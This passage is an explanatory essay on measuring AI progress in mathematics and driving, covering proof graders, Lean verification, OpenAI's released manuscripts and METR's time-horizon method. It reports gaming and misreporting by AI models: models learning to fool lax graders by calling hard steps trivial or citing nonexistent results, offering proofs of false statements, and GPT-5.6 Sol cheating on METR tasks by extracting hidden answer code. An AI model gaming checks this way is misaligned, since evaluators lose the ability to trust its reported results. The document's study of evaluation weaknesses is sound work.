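Suppose 1% of a model's proofs are correct, and a grader accepts all of those and 2% of the wrong ones. The grader accepts about 3% of all proofs, and about a third of those are correct. Training rewards every accepted proof, so the model also learns whatever made the grader accept the wrong ones. It might learn to describe the hardest step as obvious or to cite a theorem that sounds right. If the grader eventually accepts half of the wrong proofs, it will accept about 50% of all proofs, although still only 1% of all proofs are correct.

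Petrov and colleagues found both habits in 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently cited results that didn't exist. A careless grader would reward both habits, though the study doesn't show that proof graders caused either.

One countermeasure is to train the grader on the mistakes most likely to fool it. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers mainly solutions that had high scores but wrong answers, and estimated that this made each label 2.6 times as useful. But the grader needs new examples as the model changes, and DeepSeek wanted to avoid that continuing work.

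DeepSeek later returned to grading reasoning with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a grader that gives a whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and lists its flaws. Such a grader could learn to give a bad proof the right mark while inventing the flaws, so a second check tests whether the listed flaws exist and justify the mark. The proof-writing model is also rewarded for assessing its own work accurately. DeepSeek claims gold-medal performance on the 2025 IMO problems, but the IMO did not grade its solutions.

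Another safeguard is to ask models to prove false statements, which a good model should refuse to do. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test contains 87 items based on such statements, drawn from recent research. Marking is much easier than usual because any proof offered must be wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that language models still frequently produce supposed proofs of false statements.

Developers also have to make it worthwhile to admit failure. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem of the 2025 IMO, and two members of the team told Scientific American they considered this a major step towards preventing invented answers. A blank page is better than a confident false proof for a mathematician who has to check the work, but olympiad markers usually give both 0, so the total doesn't record the difference.

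### Proofs that a computer can check

Olympiad graders have a marking scheme, but nobody has one for an unsolved research problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Another way to check a proof is to use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The check takes little computation, and its result is about as certain as anything in mathematics.

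The result is still pass or fail. Lean lets users mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", so a grader can count the remaining gaps, but that count has the same weakness as counting lemmas. The ten-lemma proof of Goldbach's conjecture would contain one "sorry". Lean can label the other nine lemmas with complete reliability, but those labels don't show how much of the difficulty is left.

Writing a formal proof is also much harder than checking one. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, recent systems can cost over $50 per problem, and in May 2026 models could not yet use Lean reliably on difficult research questions. Petrov and colleagues add that Lean can reject a mostly correct argument over a minor error.

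Lean also can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. If someone formalised Goldbach's conjecture but left out the word "prime", Lean would accept a trivial proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two whole numbers. People have to check the statement, although that usually takes much less time than checking the proof.

A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof it was translated from is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra their wrong proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked for a translation into Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorisation. The repair was helpful, but anyone who took the Lean proof to mean that the original was correct would have been mistaken.

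They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof, published in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments.

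Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has strong support, but people still need to review the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that, in general, faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical text is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument concerns the worst case, so many ordinary papers could still be translated accurately.

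### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results from a version of Astra, all with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the code contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results.

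OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, selected after the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and promised more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

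About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors and described the manuscripts as raw research data.

The first errors were found within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three, although a wrong sign looks like the kind of slip for which an olympiad contestant loses one mark. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims or a citation in others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*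 (2026).

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this counts only problems that someone had found by then, so it is not an estimate of the error rate. Readers also cannot infer the quality of the unformalised results from the formalised ones, because easier proofs may have been simpler for the model to formalise, and an attempt to formalise a false proof would probably fail.

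Experts could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the unformalised manuscripts. If they found no serious error in 30, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% contained one, by the rule used earlier for miles without a death. But finding willing experts for all 30 would be difficult. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a specialist in Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found only seven relevant, and only one had formal verification. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

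By late November the share of main results with Lean proofs was still about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The 372 families amount to about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but OpenAI chose what to publish and one family can cover several results, so this is not a success rate.

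Some manuscripts are so badly written that they are hard to assess. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. As a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lean doesn't check clarity, novelty or importance, so a formally verified paper could get the same reception. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has said that its involvement does not validate the results, and that publication is only the first step towards understanding them.

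On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had also proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

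## Task length: one scale for driving and mathematics

A score of 5 out of 7 for a proof can't be compared directly with 500 miles between takeovers. METR, a research organisation, has tried to put such different results on one scale by asking how long each task would take a person. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the system completes half the time. METR has calculated a time horizon from Tesla owners' records. A system with a one-hour horizon may take only a few minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

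A single attempt earns no partial credit toward the horizon. In Barak's comparison, a coach can follow an athlete's progress by measuring the height of every jump. METR's method is more like setting up hurdles of many heights and recording only whether the athlete clears each one. Those pass-or-fail results are enough to find the height, in centimetres, that the athlete clears half the time.

### Turning passes and failures into minutes

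*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and AI research. It takes a person three seconds to do one of the shortest tasks, picking out a certain type of file from four names, and eight hours to do one of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies.

The calculation needs two inputs for each task. The human time is the geometric mean of the times that skilled people took to complete it, or the researchers' own estimate if they had no usable measurement. The AI result is a pass or a fail on each of about eight attempts. If a task has a graded score, Kwa and colleagues convert it to a pass or a fail by comparing it with a human standard. They then fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each system's results:

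p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the system's passes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or 1.8. A system with a 100-minute horizon would then complete 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

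The horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over those years the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Horizons for an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, consistent with the factor of five that the formula gives for a slope of 0.6.

### Mathematics contests and Tesla's driving

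In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other fields, including mathematics contests and driving. METR used published results rather than running new experiments, and estimated how long tasks take humans where nobody had measured it.

For mathematics, METR used Mock AIME, practice versions of the AIME contest. The exam has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. If the times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, they range from about 5 to 24 minutes.

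METR then adjusted for failed attempts. It estimated that a contestant good enough to answer about ten questions, roughly one of the top 250 in the United States, would have a 98% chance of getting the first question right and a 10% chance of getting the last one right. Dividing the time spent on a question by the chance of success gives the total time such contestants would need, on average, if they took turns until one succeeded. The last question then counts as a task of about four hours, longer than the whole exam.

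This adjustment more than halves the doubling time. A model that progressed from the easiest question to the hardest would have lengthened its horizon fivefold (2.3 doublings) without the adjustment, and almost fiftyfold (5.6 doublings) with it. METR found that the slope for Mock AIME was about the same for weak and strong models, which supports the adjustment because it suggests that the estimated lengths reflect difficulty reasonably well.

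For driving, METR used the distances between disengagements that Tesla owners had logged on the FSD Community Tracker. It converted these distances to times by weighting city and highway miles equally and assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the highway. If a version of the software averages 200 miles between disengagements, the 100 city miles take 3.3 hours and the 100 highway miles take 1.7, so the mean time between failures is 5 hours.

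METR converted this mean into a 50% horizon by assuming that the car is equally likely to fail in every minute. The chance of driving for a time t without a failure is then e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time between failures. Setting this to one half gives t = m ln 2, or about 3.5 hours for a mean of 5 hours.

| Field | Human time | What counts as success | Doubling time, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
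| Mathematics contests (Mock AIME) | Estimated from the length of the exam | The correct final answer | About 3 months |
| Software tasks | Measured for most tasks | Meeting a human standard | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Driving (Tesla) | Distance divided by an assumed speed | No disengagement | About 20 months |

At these rates, the horizon for contests grows sixteenfold in a year, while the horizon for Tesla's driving grows by about 50%. METR's page for new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still referred readers to this comparison in 2026.

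### Does an hour mean the same in both fields?

METR calls each individual result noisy. Most of the tests are easier than real work because they are cheap to run and score, and many of the estimated horizons are longer than any task in the test. The driving figure also has all the biases of volunteers' disengagement records. METR considered the bigger problem to be that the data cover only Tesla, because Waymo was probably far ahead. It left Waymo out because the company didn't publish the data METR needed.

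Waymo publishes other figures, and the horizon calculated from them depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Its test cars in California averaged 19,234 miles per disengagement in 2025. At 30 miles per hour, that gives a horizon of about 440 hours. Its driverless taxis have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which gives about 34,000 hours. Both horizons are in hours of human driving, but they aren't comparable with each other or with Tesla's.

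A long drive also differs from a long mathematics problem because it is easier to split into independent pieces. According to METR's measurements page, solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work divides easily in this way. A ten-hour drive is much closer to that than to a ten-hour proof, since a new driver could take over at any service station without losing progress. The mathematics horizon grows when models learn to solve harder problems, while the driving horizon grows when cars make fewer mistakes on the same roads. The comparison therefore shows that Tesla's failure rate was falling slowly, but not that driving is harder to learn than mathematics.

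Some tasks don't fit the scale. METR found that the length of a video is only weakly related to how hard it is for a model to answer questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, even though the model got a third of the questions about the longer videos wrong. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison, which excludes tests on which, for most models, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by less than about 1.3.

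### A half-life for AI agents

The assumption that METR made for Tesla, a constant chance of failure per minute, may also describe work on a computer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to METR's software tasks. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by running programs. If its chance of failing is the same in every minute of human working time, its success rate halves over a fixed length of task, just as a radioactive substance halves over a fixed time:

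p = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. This gives the same p-to-the-L formula as adding long numbers, with length measured in minutes instead of digits. The explanation also implies that agents seldom recover from their mistakes, because an agent that repaired them would do better on long tasks than the formula predicts.

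For a 100-minute horizon, the two curves compare as follows:

| Length of task | Success with a constant hazard | Success with a logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 50 minutes | 71% | 65% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 200 minutes | 25% | 35% |
| 400 minutes | 6% | 23% |

Ord judged that the constant hazard fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic did, with one adjustable number instead of two. But the human results looked different. People completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

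One possible reason is that people repair their mistakes. Another is that the figures combine people of different ability, which makes the hazard appear to fall even if nobody's hazard changes. Combining tasks of different difficulty can have the same effect. An agent with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest would complete 75% of 10-minute tasks, 62% of 20-minute ones and 52% of 40-minute ones. A constant hazard that matched the 75% would give 56% and 31% for the longer tasks.

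Ord later changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. In terms of the half-life h, the curve is p = 2^(−(t/h)^k). The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every AI system and usually about 0.6. It was about 0.37 for humans, so people and agents still seem to cope differently with long tasks.

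### From 50% to 99.9%

Half of all attempts is a low standard for most work, and the three curves give very different answers about higher ones. For a system with a 100-minute horizon at 50%, they predict these horizons at other success rates:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
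| 90% | 15 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 1.4 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 99.9% | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

With a constant hazard, the horizon at success rate p is ln p / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. Above 99%, each further nine of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by 10. The divisor is about 14 with the logistic curve and 46 with the Weibull, so small differences between the curves become very large at high reliability.

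METR's data are not enough to determine which curve is right. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but in his fits the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he mainly concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon.

Measuring it directly would take many more tasks, most of them very short. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, a researcher needs about 300 independent passes in a row, by the same rule that gave the mileage for crash-free driving. The tasks also have to be almost free of scoring errors. If the scoring program rejects correct solutions on 1% of them, even a flawless system can't score above 99%.

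METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% horizons have had nearly identical doubling times. Even if METR is right, a system with a constant hazard needs about six doublings to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 99% of the time. At the 2025 rates, that would take about a year and a half in mathematics contests and ten years in Tesla's driving.

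For a car, even a 99% success rate is far too low. The human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so at 30 miles per hour they complete 99.99% of one-hour drives without one. To match them, a car would need a 50% horizon of about 6,100 hours if the hazard is constant, or about 36,000 hours under the logistic model. That is too far to extrapolate when judging a car. Once a car has driven enough miles, counting the failures that matter is much better, and before then the 50% horizon provides almost no information about them.

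Much lower reliability is acceptable in mathematics than in driving, because a failed attempt does little harm if somebody can recognise it. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, seven attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one correct solution. A proof checker such as Lean can then pick out a valid formal proof. Repeated attempts don't help in the same way with driving, because a later safe journey doesn't undo a crash.

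But retries help less than this calculation suggests, because attempts at the same problem are not independent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. More attempts would therefore have raised its success rate on those tasks from about half to about two-thirds at most. When answers are hard to check, as with many of OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts, a mathematician who receives seven attempts also has to work out which is correct.

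### Above 16 hours

A horizon is easiest to measure when the test includes many tasks of about that length, some of which the system fails. METR has too few long tasks to measure the best systems well. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

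Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
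|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. The usual rule has a weakness too, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. Someone still has to judge what counts as a pass, just as companies that counted disengagements had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety.

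### Are minutes a natural unit?

People often use graphs of test scores to judge whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. This works only if equal gains in the score represent equal gains in ability, which may not be true even when the score ranks systems correctly. In Barak's example, the athlete's jumps improved steadily, but the percentage of hurdles cleared made progress seem to speed up and then slow down.

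A jumping coach can check the percentages against centimetres, but a mathematics test has no comparable unit of difficulty. Scores will rise sharply when models reach a level of difficulty where the test happens to have many questions, and stall where it has few. A rise from 40% to 60% may therefore represent more or less progress than a rise from 20% to 40%.

The time horizon is partly a response to this problem, because a minute is the same length on every test. Time also has a true zero, so an hour is twice as long as half an hour whoever wrote the questions. But the horizon measures a task by how long it takes a person, and some people take much longer than others. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model's horizon on those tasks would be longer by the same factor if METR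 used the contractors' times.

Equal steps in minutes need not be equal steps in ability. METR's January 2026 task-length estimates were 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 was half as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when measured in minutes, but only a tenth as large when measured in doublings. METR's graphs use doublings, which is reasonable, but measuring tasks in minutes doesn't require it.

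Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. They estimated how task difficulty rises with human time from the data, rather than assuming that each doubling of time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a logistic curve did.

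The same analysis provides the best defence of METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each system an ability score using item response theory. This method from educational testing estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. After rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. The flat stretch affects only part of the range, but a system's score depends on all its tasks. METR's trend may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its values in minutes are wrong.

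This defence is limited because the ability score has no natural unit either. Its spacing rests on the assumption that each step in ability changes the odds of success by a fixed factor. The match on software tasks also does not carry over to other fields. Nobody has shown that an extra doubling on Mock AIME represents as much progress as an extra doubling in Tesla's driving.

However, many useful claims don't need equal steps. Forecasting when systems will be able to complete software tasks that take a person a month requires the horizon to grow regularly, not to be proportional to ability. Someone can also say that the horizon is doubling faster than before without claiming anything about an underlying ability.

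Even that more modest claim depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed the change mainly to the new tasks, which lowered its estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. Both figures predate March, when METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.
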